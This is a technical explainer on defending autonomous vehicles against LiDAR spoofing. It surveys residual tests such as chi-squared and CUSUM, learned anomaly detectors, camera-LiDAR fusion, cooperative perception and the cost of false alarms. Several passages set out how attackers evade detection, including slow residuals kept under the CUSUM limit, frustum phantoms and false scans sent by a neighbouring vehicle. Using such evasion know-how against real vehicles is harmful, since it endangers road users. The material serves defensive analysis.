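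Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the SLAM result with dead reckoning, which tracks the vehicle's movement from acceleration, rotation and wheel measurements. A laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect those sensors. The check calculates

D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

where the two errors measure how far the SLAM result differs from dead reckoning, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the SLAM position and relies on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

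Two of the three SLAM programs in the experiments already combined LiDAR with inertial measurements, but the attack still worked on them. Blending the inertial measurements with the false data didn't prevent the attack, but keeping the two sources separate made their disagreement visible.

On two simulated test courses, ISD-SLAM detected attacks with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97. Nagata and colleagues didn't test it in the real world, and they say that suitable weights are hard to choose for an unknown route. The attacks in these tests caused large, abrupt errors, but according to an earlier analysis they cite, an error of 29 centimetres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. A small error that builds up slowly would be much harder to detect, because dead reckoning also drifts gradually.

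### From a residual to an alarm

A residual of 20 centimetres may be normal for one sensor and extraordinary for another. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, describe two standard ways to decide when it should trigger an alarm. Both start by converting the residuals into a single score,

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r is the list of residuals in one scan and Σ describes how much they normally vary, individually and together. With a single measurement, this is just z = (r/σ)², where σ is the residual's normal standard deviation. A residual twice as large as σ scores 4.

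The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a threshold. It is named after the distribution that z follows when the residuals are normally distributed. For one measurement, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of scans. If σ is 10 centimetres, this threshold corresponds to a residual of just under 26 centimetres.

The injected patterns that Sato and colleagues measured shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans, which would score about 12 and trigger the alarm. But if the detector's boxes around real cars normally jitter by 20 centimetres, σ is 20 centimetres and the score falls to about 3. The phantom's movement is then within the normal range.

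The chi-squared test judges every scan separately, so it can't distinguish one moderately large residual from ten in a row. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The constant b allows for normal noise. With m measurements, z averages m when there is no attack, so b has to be greater than m. Otherwise S tends to grow even in normal operation and eventually causes a false alarm, however high τ is.

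Suppose a check follows the distance to one obstacle, with σ = 10 centimetres, b = 2 and τ = 7, and an attacker starts shifting that distance in scan 2. At these settings, CUSUM raises false alarms in fewer than 1 per cent of scans, so its advantage below doesn't come from allowing it more false alarms.

| Scan | Residual | z | z − b | S | Chi-squared alarm | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
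| 1 | 6 cm | 0.36 | −1.64 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 17 cm | 2.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | No | No |
| 3 | 20 cm | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.89 | No | No |
| 4 | 16 cm | 2.56 | 0.56 | 3.45 | No | No |
| 5 | 21 cm | 4.41 | 2.41 | 5.86 | No | No |
| 6 | 22 cm | 4.84 | 2.84 | 8.70 | No | Yes |

None of the six residuals is large enough to trigger the chi-squared test, but together they trigger CUSUM. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) gives the same reason for using CUSUM against small, persistent errors. It also describes a version that keeps a separate total for each measurement, which can help locate the false data.

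### Slow attacks

CUSUM has a blind spot of its own. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), which deals with false satellite timing signals, gives a formula for how long the test takes when the score stays constant:

delay = (⌊τ/(z − b)⌋ + 1) × time between scans

The brackets mean that the result of the division is rounded down. The formula applies only if z is greater than b. At or below b, the total never grows and the alarm never comes. With the settings from the example, an attacker who could hold the residual constant would face these delays:

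| Residual in every scan | Chi-squared test | CUSUM | Distance travelled at 20 m/s before CUSUM alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 cm | 1 scan | 2 scans | 4 m |
| 20 cm | Never | 4 scans | 8 m |
| 15 cm | Never | 29 scans | 58 m |
| 14 cm | Never | Never | No alarm |

The error from a constant residual of 14 centimetres can build up. After each scan, a tracker moves its estimate part of the way towards the new measurement and makes its next prediction from there. If it moves by 30 per cent of the residual, the estimate shifts by 4.2 centimetres per scan. After ten seconds, or 100 scans, it is 4.2 metres from where it started. The largest residual that the chi-squared test allows would move the estimate almost twice as fast, so CUSUM limits the attack but does not stop it.

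The estimation error such an attack can cause also depends on the machine. Murguia and Ruths prove that, in a linear system where disturbances die out by themselves, an attack that never triggers the chi-squared alarm can cause only a limited error, with a limit proportional to the square root of the alarm threshold. If disturbances grow by themselves, the error can grow without limit.

A long period without alarms may itself be suspicious, because normal noise triggers occasional false alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never cross the threshold, from hidden attacks, which cross it exactly as often as normal noise does. At ten scans a second, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has a 37 per cent chance of raising no alarm for ten seconds, but only a 5 per cent chance of raising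 none for thirty. An operator who tracks the alarm rate could therefore notice a zero-alarm attack after a while. Tracking the rate would not reveal a hidden attack, which can also make the residual arbitrarily large in the 1 per cent of scans that trigger an alarm.

These worst-case attackers know the vehicle's prediction model and the test's settings, and can read and replace every measurement. A phantom also has to appear somewhere before it can drift, so slow attacks are a more immediate danger to the vehicle's position estimate, or to systems whose internal data an attacker can change.

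An attacker inside the vehicle may not need the design data, though. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) tests this in a lane-keeping simulation. The car was out of its lane for 9.21 of 9.6 seconds, while a chi-squared test raised an alarm on 0.3 per cent of samples and five learned detectors on 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. All six were set to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

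*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes the same weakness in drones that monitor their residuals. It points to detectors that examine whole trajectories, because a sequence can be abnormal even when every state in it looks plausible. These detectors still can't recognise a false history that matches a genuine one.

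### Learned anomaly detectors

The tests above need a model of how the vehicle and its surroundings normally behave. Engineers can't easily write such a model by hand for a camera image or a full point cloud, so they train one on normal data. The resulting anomaly detector can run alongside a learned policy on the same observations.

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the anomaly score is the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² between the input x and the reconstruction x̂. A powerful autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well too, and even an ideal one would likely reconstruct a phantom well if it looks like an ordinary car.

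A *one-class model* learns what normal data look like from normal examples alone. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) records images while a robot carries out its task normally. It later compares each new image's features with those of the recorded images, and flags the new image if even the closest match differs too much.

*Next-observation prediction* computes the residual with a learned model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a world model, a network trained to predict observations and rewards from a robot's actions. The model predicts several steps ahead, and the method flags the situation if the prediction errors exceed a threshold. The policy was trained on the same data as the world model, so the method assumes the policy isn't prepared for situations the model predicts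 badly.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft controlled by a learned landing policy. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of anomaly a third of the way through other flights. The table shows the best detector for five of these anomalies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The false-alarm column is based on a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps, while the delay is based on each detector's own threshold and can't exceed 334 steps.

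| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of normal data | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 steps |
| Sudden change in how the craft moves | Next-state prediction | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 steps |
| Gradual change in how the craft moves | Next-state prediction | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 steps |
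| Observations arrive late | Next-state prediction | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 steps |

The late observations most closely resemble a good phantom. Each is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself and is wrong only for that moment. Even the best detector separated them poorly from normal observations.

The delays are long partly because the next-state detector used a cautious threshold, equal to its highest score on a separate set of normal data. A detector based on recent statistics detected the gradual change after 81 steps on average, but with a lower AUROC of 0.799. CUSUM averaged an AUROC of 0.495 across all nine anomalies, which is no better than chance; adding up scores over time doesn't help if they barely respond to the anomaly.

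The benchmark also shows how easily a test can make a detector look better than it is. One method had an average AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared later, abnormal steps with earlier, normal ones. But its scores also rose towards the end of normal flights, and when they compared steps from the same point in the flight, the AUROC fell to 0.539.

The spacecraft's state is only eight numbers, and none of the anomalies was a false object, so we can't predict from these results how well a detector would recognise a LiDAR phantom. But they show that a high score on sensor noise is a poor predictor of how a detector handles plausible but false observations.

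### Unusual scenes without an attack

An anomaly detector flags unusual scenes, most of which are real. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, give the example of a car trained mainly in cities that encounters a country road, extreme weather or strange traffic. A warning would be useful there because the policy may drive badly, even though the obstacles on the country road are real.

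A phantom car in a queue of traffic may be one of the most ordinary things the vehicle encounters all day, while a real overturned lorry is rare. If the vehicle treated a high anomaly score as proof of spoofing, it could brake for the phantom and ignore the lorry.

Aljaafari and colleagues adopt a distinction between sensory anomalies, which change the observations, and semantic ones, which change how the environment behaves. Sensory anomalies include both spoofing and sensor failure. Their detector checks for sensory and semantic anomalies using only two statistics for each reading: the average over a recent window, and how closely the latest value resembles the earlier values in that window. They report that it is about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competing methods and uses roughly a six-hundredth of the computation.

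They conclude that many different anomalies leave similar traces in a few simple statistics. Detecting an anomaly therefore takes little computation, but identifying its cause is harder. If fog, a faulty sensor and an attack all change the same two statistics, the vehicle can't determine from the alarm alone which of them is present.

### The distance lost while waiting

Each extra scan adds evidence to a temporal check, but the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. At ten scans a second, four scans take 0.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) covers 8 metres. The car would cover 42 metres during ADoPT's 2.1 seconds, and 14 metres with ADoPT's faster version.

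If the obstacle is real, travelling eight metres before reacting can cause a crash. With the default values in Autoware's stopping-distance formula, a vehicle at this speed needs 88.7 metres to stop, including a 2-metre margin. Suppose a stationary car is exactly that far away and the vehicle waits four scans before it reacts. Even after using up the margin, it will be 6 metres short, and at the same deceleration it will hit the car at about 6 metres per second, or 22 kilometres an hour. Harder braking could still prevent the crash.

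The vehicle could instead start braking immediately and release the brakes if the check finds a phantom. The check then doesn't delay braking for a real obstacle, but an attacker can make the vehicle brake for at least as long as the check takes.

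## Checking whether sensors and vehicles agree

A second sensor can check whether an obstacle is real without waiting for more scans. If the LiDAR detects a car 20 metres ahead and the camera image shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. To avoid this contradiction, an attacker also has to spoof the camera so that a car appears in the same place at the same time.

Comparing sensors to detect injected objects depends on assumptions that often go unstated. The sensors must fail independently, so that whatever causes a false reading in one doesn't also cause one in the other. Their fields of view must overlap, because a camera that can't see a place provides no evidence about it. The vehicle also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between the sensors.

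### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

Suppose two independent sensors each miss a real object 1 per cent of the time and report a false one equally often. If the vehicle accepts only objects that both sensors report, it accepts a false object only when both err at once, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent of the time. But it loses a real object whenever either sensor misses it, which happens 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent of the time. If the vehicle instead accepts anything that either sensor reports, it loses real objects 0.01 per cent of the time and accepts false ones 1.99 per cent of the time.

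An attacker who controls the LiDAR makes the difference much larger. The table also includes a majority vote with a third sensor that has the same error rates.

| Rule | Real objects missed, no attack | False objects, no attack | LiDAR phantom accepted | Object hidden from the LiDAR missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 100% | 1% |
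| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2% | 2% |

Each two-sensor rule fails completely against one kind of attack. The vote withstands both, as long as the attacker controls only one sensor.

All three rules are less reliable when the sensors' errors share a cause. If half of each sensor's false objects come from something that affects both sensors, the two report the same false object about 0.5 per cent of the time, 50 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

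Darkness is a more ordinary problem. Yahia and colleagues point out that a camera in low light can miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects, and a simple consistency check would then discard the obstacle. If the camera misses 30 per cent of pedestrians at night, a vehicle that requires both sensors to detect a pedestrian misses about 31 per cent. How the vehicle should respond to a disagreement depends on how harmful each mistake would be, which the next section covers.

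### Combining camera and LiDAR data

Most systems that use several sensors combine their data in a more elaborate way, called sensor fusion. To match a LiDAR point with the camera image, software calculates which pixel the point should appear in:

u = f·x/z and v = f·y/z

Here x and y are the point's sideways and vertical distances from the camera's axis, z is its distance ahead, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The pixel's position relative to the image centre is (u, v).

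*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three designs for combining camera and LiDAR data. In a cascaded design, one sensor's detections guide the processing of the other's data. Frustum PointNet, for example, finds a car in the image and then searches for it only among the LiDAR points that fall inside the car's bounding box. In feature-level fusion, a network combines features from both sensors before it detects any objects. In the third design, which Apollo uses, each sensor has its own detector and the software merges their detections.

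Combining camera and LiDAR data can stop simple attacks. Phantoms made by adding up to 200 LiDAR points without regard to the camera image generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of four fusion models. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack. Adding a camera doesn't guarantee protection, since the fusion model in *ATLAS* also accepted over a third of the densest parked phantoms.

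### The frustum attack

A single camera measures direction but not distance. Doubling a point's coordinates relative to the camera (x, y, z) leaves its pixel coordinates (u, v) unchanged, so points 20 and 40 metres away can fall on the same pixel. The lines of sight through a car's box in the image form a pyramid that widens with distance, and the part that contains the scene is called a frustum. A LiDAR phantom anywhere in that frustum matches pixels that show a real car.

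Hallyburton and colleagues used this to attack fusion without tampering with the camera. They simulated over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which used fusion, by adding 2 to 200 points between 10 metres in front of a real car and 30 metres behind it. With each detector, at least one phantom succeeded for nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away. Against most detectors, the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average.

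These figures are for the attacker's best choice for each car, found by trying many distances and numbers of points. An attacker on the road couldn't run those trials first, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The results still show that fusion is highly vulnerable to phantoms placed in line with real objects.

The attack can also move or hide a real car. In one example, it placed 20 spoofed points 7 metres behind a car that was 25 metres away and had 238 genuine points. Frustum PointNet, which reports only one object per frustum, reported the phantom instead of the real car. At 35 metres, a suitable attack could hide half of the cars from every detector except EPNET.

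The physical test was more limited. Hallyburton and colleagues placed a spoofing device behind a parked car and moved a cluster of false points to different distances in a VLP-16 LiDAR's point cloud. They repeated the test with the car moving, but the spoofing device and the LiDAR stayed still. Aiming at a LiDAR on a moving vehicle is harder, although Sato and colleagues have since done it with other attacks.

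In simulation, the phantoms also passed a chi-squared test in the tracker. The researchers injected ten clusters over two seconds behind a car waiting at an intersection, placing each one closer than the last. The tracker accepted eight and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another case, injecting five clusters in one second made a car on a motorway appear to accelerate away, which could make adaptive cruise control speed up towards it.

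They tested the eighth system, Apollo, by adding a phantom to recorded simulator data and replaying Apollo's driving commands in the simulator. The vehicle made an emergency stop. Because the commands came from a recording, the test wasn't fully closed-loop.

The single-scan checks offered little help. At least 92 per cent of successful frustum attacks passed CARLO, because few beams pass through a phantom behind a real car. The attacker could also make CARLO reject real objects by adding points behind them. In some tests, it rejected more than 40 per cent of objects 50 metres away.

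### A phantom in both the camera and the LiDAR

A more ambitious attacker could make the same phantom appear to both the camera and the LiDAR on an empty stretch of road. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared image for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR.

Khan and Hasan ran their experiment entirely in software, inserting image patches and LiDAR points into 400 KITTI scenes, each with a phantom 20 to 40 metres ahead. They tested one detector, PointPillars, in a pipeline that, by their description, attaches image features to the LiDAR points before detection. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the intended kind of object, overlapping the intended location, with a confidence above 0.5.

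| Phantom | Successful attacks | Success rate | Average confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The pedestrian result depends heavily on the confidence threshold. The median confidence of the successful pedestrians was 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to that value would have cut the pedestrian success rate to about 42 per cent.

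A larger problem is that Khan and Hasan's experiment doesn't show whether the camera patches mattered. PointPillars is normally a LiDAR-only detector, and Hallyburton and colleagues list it as one. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it accepted 83.6 per cent of nearby phantoms from LiDAR points alone. Khan and Hasan don't report tests with only the points, only the patches, or misplaced patches. Without those controls, the 85.5 per cent may mostly reflect how easily false points cause PointPillars to report an object, rather than a weakness in fusion.

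Building the attack would be much harder than editing the data. The attacker would need to know how the vehicle's camera and LiDAR are aligned, and deliver both signals within the same fusion cycle, which typically lasts about a tenth of a second. Sunlight could also wash out the infrared image.

If the picture and the LiDAR phantom are at different distances, their apparent sizes stop matching as the vehicle approaches. Suppose the phantom is 30 metres ahead and the surface carrying the picture is 15 metres ahead. After the vehicle advances 5 metres, the phantom should look 1.2 times as large, but the picture looks 1.5 times as large. The attacker would have to keep redrawing the picture to preserve the match.

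### What a second camera adds

Two cameras side by side can measure distance, which closes part of the gap that the frustum attack exploits. The distance is

z = f·b/d

where b is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two images.

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares stereo disparities with those calculated from LiDAR distances. The check marks a pixel as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5 per cent. It raises an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels in the whole view exceeds a threshold.

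In tests on KITTI data, the check caught 99.5 to 99.9 per cent of attacks, with the threshold set for false-alarm rates of 0 to 5 per cent. Matching whole objects between the two sensors caught only about 65 per cent, because many attacks didn't cover an important object. However, the simulated attacks were large, with a fake object 2.5 metres wide at 6 to 10 metres, bright spots across much of a camera image, or both.

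A small frustum phantom would be harder to detect. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 25 metres away has a disparity of 14 pixels and a phantom 7 metres behind it has 10.9, a difference just large enough to count as inconsistent. If the car were 50 metres away, the phantom would have to be more than 37 metres behind it to count as inconsistent. Twenty false points would also barely change the share of inconsistent pixels across the whole view.

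More cameras can help identify which sensor is wrong. The researchers used one LiDAR and three cameras, and compared depth measurements in groups of three sensors. Every group that contains an attacked sensor should raise an alarm, so the pattern of alarms identifies the sensor:

| Sensors compared | LiDAR attacked | Camera 1 attacked | Camera 2 attacked | Camera 3 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
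| LiDAR, camera 1, camera 3 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| LiDAR, camera 2, camera 3 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Cameras 1, 2 and 3 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

With the false-alarm rate set to 1 per cent, the method identified the attacked sensor about 98 per cent of the time. It assumes that the attacker has deceived at most one of the four sensors. If two were attacked, all three groups could raise an alarm, and the method would then wrongly identify camera 3 as the attacked sensor.

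Cameras are also vulnerable. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small scratch on a lens or its cover can turn a headlight into a streak that distorts distance estimates. In tests on driving images, single-camera depth networks placed vehicles up to 32 per cent too close or 36 per cent too far away. A car 25 metres away could appear at 17 or 34 metres, and the camera would disagree with a correct LiDAR reading. The attacker needs physical access to the camera beforehand. Stereo cameras are vulnerable to optical attacks too. He and colleagues describe an earlier one that aims two bright lights at a stereo pair to create a false disparity.

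A separate check on the camera could reduce this risk. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes fixed laser patterns that disrupt both object recognition and camera-LiDAR fusion. It also describes a small detector that runs on a compact computer and recognises these patterns with over 90 per cent accuracy.

### Radar and thermal cameras

Radar uses a different kind of signal from a camera or LiDAR, so a laser or projected image shouldn't affect it. But if the fusion software uses radar only to refine camera detections, it can't use radar to catch the camera's mistakes.

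Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five fusion models: two object detectors and three depth estimators. They attacked either the camera or the radar in recorded data, never both. The strongest vertical blur in the front camera image reduced both detectors' average precision by about a quarter. Adding enough ghost points to increase the number of radar points by 50 per cent reduced it by 2 per cent for one detector and 7 per cent for the other.

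The gap was larger in one of the depth models. Its average error rose from 2.0 to 10.4 with the blurred images, but to less than 2.1 with the radar ghosts.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors filter radar data. The detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar measurements that match. This discards many false radar points, but it could also discard a genuine radar measurement of a car that the camera missed. The test measured overall accuracy and didn't include a convincing radar phantom of a car at a chosen place, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to one.

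To use radar as an independent check, the software would have to compare the sensors before filtering. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the difference between the two sensors' distance measurements by the sum of their uncertainties. If a camera estimates 20 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and radar measures 26 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, the score is 6/2.5 = 2.4. A high score shows that the measurements conflict, but not which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a prediction from earlier observations to decide, but haven't tested this.

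Radar can also produce false detections without an attack. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists clutter from roads, guardrails and nearby vehicles, as well as ghosts caused by signals that bounce along several paths. If one of these false detections coincided with a LiDAR phantom, the radar would seem to confirm the phantom.

A thermal camera measures heat, so a LiDAR phantom should leave no trace in its image. Yahia and colleagues tested this with their mirror attacks. Where the LiDAR reported a phantom car, the thermal image showed the same temperature as the surrounding ground. In the attack that hid a traffic cone, the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against the warmer road.

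The published results include example images but no detection or false-alarm rates. The temperature difference can disappear in hot weather, and thermal cameras have lower resolution than ordinary ones. A missing heat signature is also weak evidence that nothing is there, because a car parked overnight or a cardboard box can be as cold as the road.

### Comparing scans with a neighbouring vehicle

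A second vehicle can scan the scene from a different position, where a laser aimed at the first vehicle probably has no effect. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure called fault detection, identification and isolation, which detects a disagreement between two vehicles' scans, identifies the type of attack, and excludes the affected area from the obstacle map.

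Suppose car A asks car B for its scan. The software converts B's points to A's coordinates and works out each car's occupied area, which includes both the obstacles and the ground hidden behind them. If any part of an obstacle detected by A lies outside B's occupied area, the software classifies the obstacle as a phantom. Otherwise it accepts the obstacle as real. Finally, it compares the points that don't belong to any detected obstacle, because these may be left over from an attempt to hide something.

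The car then avoids only places that both scans mark as occupied. This removes a phantom that is missing from B's scan but can still protect a hidden pedestrian. In the removal attack the researchers consider, the attacker hides the pedestrian by adding false points in front of them. The ground behind the false points then counts as hidden, so A's occupied area still includes the pedestrian.

The procedure was tested in the driving simulator CARLA with two cars 20 metres apart. One scenario had a pedestrian and no attack, one had a false cylinder 8 metres in front of car A, and two had false points that hid the pedestrian. The procedure classified all four correctly and kept the pedestrian's location marked as unsafe. In a separate simulation, a car steered around an unsafe area. The four scenarios show that the procedure can work, but not how often it would err in ordinary traffic.

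Some removal attacks would defeat the rule. In Yahia and colleagues' attack, a mirror made the map show free space where a cone stood. If this happened to car A, it would have no occupied area there, so the procedure would leave the cone out even if car B detected it clearly.

Position errors could cause false alarms too. If car B's estimate of its own position is wrong by 3 metres, a real obstacle in its scan will appear 3 metres from where car A detects it, and the procedure could classify the obstacle as a phantom. The researchers exclude attacks on positioning, but Nagata and colleagues caused position errors of that size by spoofing a LiDAR.

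### When a neighbour sends false data

The procedure assumes that at most one attack is under way and that a spoofer can affect only one LiDAR. It therefore has no defence against a neighbouring car that sends a false scan. Without a laser or a view of car A's sensors, an attacker who controls car B could report empty road where a pedestrian is standing. Car A avoids only places that both scans mark as occupied, so it would remove the pedestrian from its map even though its own LiDAR had detected them.

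Accepting obstacles from either car would prevent this but let car B add phantoms to car A's map. A majority vote among three cars could reject one false scan if all three could see the place, but on many roads no third car will have a clear view. An attacker who could pose as several cars could also win the vote.

Digital signatures could make it harder to pose as another car, but they only show who sent a scan and that nobody changed it on the way. If someone is spoofing car B's LiDAR, car B will sign and send the false scan as if it were genuine.

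## When an alarm justifies ignoring an obstacle

If a vehicle ignores an obstacle flagged by a spoofing check and the check is wrong, it may hit a real car. If it brakes as usual, the alarm has made no difference. The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct and how much harm would result from ignoring a real obstacle or braking for a fake one.

### The trade-off as a curve

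A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how many false alarms a check raises for each level of detection. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine objects that the check flags. The vertical axis is the detection rate, which is another name for recall. Each decision threshold gives one point on the curve. The invented check from the first section, which examined 100 phantoms and 9,900 genuine objects, gives these points:

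| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A check that flags objects at random lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A good check's curve rises steeply from the bottom left. No check's curve can rise above the diagonal by more than the total variation distance between genuine and spoofed histories, so if the imitation is perfect, every check lies on the diagonal.

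For Shadow-Catcher, Hau and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for fake cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists, where 0.5 would be chance. These values are high, but they average performance over all false-alarm rates, and a moving vehicle can use the detector only at very low ones.

### From scans to hours

Researchers usually report false alarms per scan or per object, which makes them sound rarer than they are. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per scan produces 360 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one per 100 hours, a detection check could be wrong on at most one scan in 3.6 million.

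Waiting for several alarms in a row helps if the errors are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per scan, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 28 hours. But errors often persist, as with a wire fence that lets beams through in every scan. If every false alarm lasts ten scans, the 360 flagged scans an hour come from 36 events, and a three-scan rule removes none of them.

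### How few alarms are real

Suppose one driving hour in 100,000 contains an attack, and a check catches 98 per cent of attacks with one false alarm per 100 hours. In 100,000 hours, the check raises 0.98 correct alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is

0.98 / (0.98 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. The check is accurate, but it has far more opportunities to be wrong than to be right. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

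Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, including two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Improving the detection rate barely changes these proportions, so Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system.

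Human operators stop trusting a system like that. In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A safety driver who had learned to dismiss false spoofing alarms would probably dismiss a real one too.

### The cost of each mistake

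Let C be the cost of hitting a real object and B the cost of braking for nothing. If p is the probability that the obstacle is spoofed, ignoring it has an average cost of (1 − p)C, because the vehicle pays C only if the obstacle is real. Braking has an average cost of pB. Ignoring the obstacle is therefore the cheaper choice only if

(1 − p)C < pB, which means p > C/(C + B)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the vehicle should ignore an obstacle only when it is more than 99.9 per cent certain that the obstacle is spoofed. If a collision is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 91 per cent. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) uses the same kind of calculation to decide when to warn of a crash, and gives a ratio of 10 as an example.

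Both B and C vary from case to case, and not every ignored obstacle leads to a collision. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a car ahead that a detector missed for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 metres per second squared, about the limit for an ordinary car, but a gentle lane change would also have worked. In the same scene, a false object required only mild braking, but it lasted 24 frames and the lost speed added up to 17.5 metres per second. C should therefore be the average harm from ignoring an obstacle in that situation, and B should include how long the disruption lasts.

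Driver-assistance systems have sometimes used the opposite rule. In 2016, Tesla planned to brake mildly at first for objects that only the radar detected, and to brake at full strength only when the system was about 99.99 per cent certain of a collision, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016). That threshold minimises expected harm only if braking hard for nothing is about 10,000 times as bad as failing to brake. It is easier to justify in a car whose driver is supposed to be watching the road and can brake instead than in a driverless car.

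### Why one alarm is not enough

In the example, an obstacle flagged by the check has a 0.1 per cent probability of being spoofed, but the cost rule requires 99.9 per cent to justify ignoring it. The table shows how rare false alarms would have to be to reach that threshold with the same attack rate and detection rate.

| One false alarm every | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.1% |
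| 10,000 hours | 9% |
| 1 million hours | 91% |
| 100 million hours | 99.9% |

A hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. No test of a spoofing check has come close to measuring a rate that low.

Attacks are more likely in some places than others. If several cars have just stopped at the same junction when nothing was there, one hour in 100 at that junction might contain an attack, and about half of the alarms would then be correct. That is a much higher share than usual, but still far below 99.9 per cent.

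Tesla's plan also relied on location. Its cars would record where the radar detected stationary objects such as bridges and road signs. If several cars drove past an object safely, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects and their locations. Radar needs some help of this kind because even the bottom of a drink can could look like a large and dangerous object (Fortune, 2016). But a car using such a list must still distinguish a familiar bridge from a lorry that has broken down beneath it.

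Several independent checks can provide much stronger evidence than one. An alarm from a check that flags 98 per cent of phantoms and 1 per cent of genuine objects multiplies the odds of spoofing by 98. In the example, the odds after the first alarm are about 1 to 1,000. Three more alarms from independent checks this accurate would raise them to about 920 to 1, a probability of 99.89 per cent, still just below the threshold.

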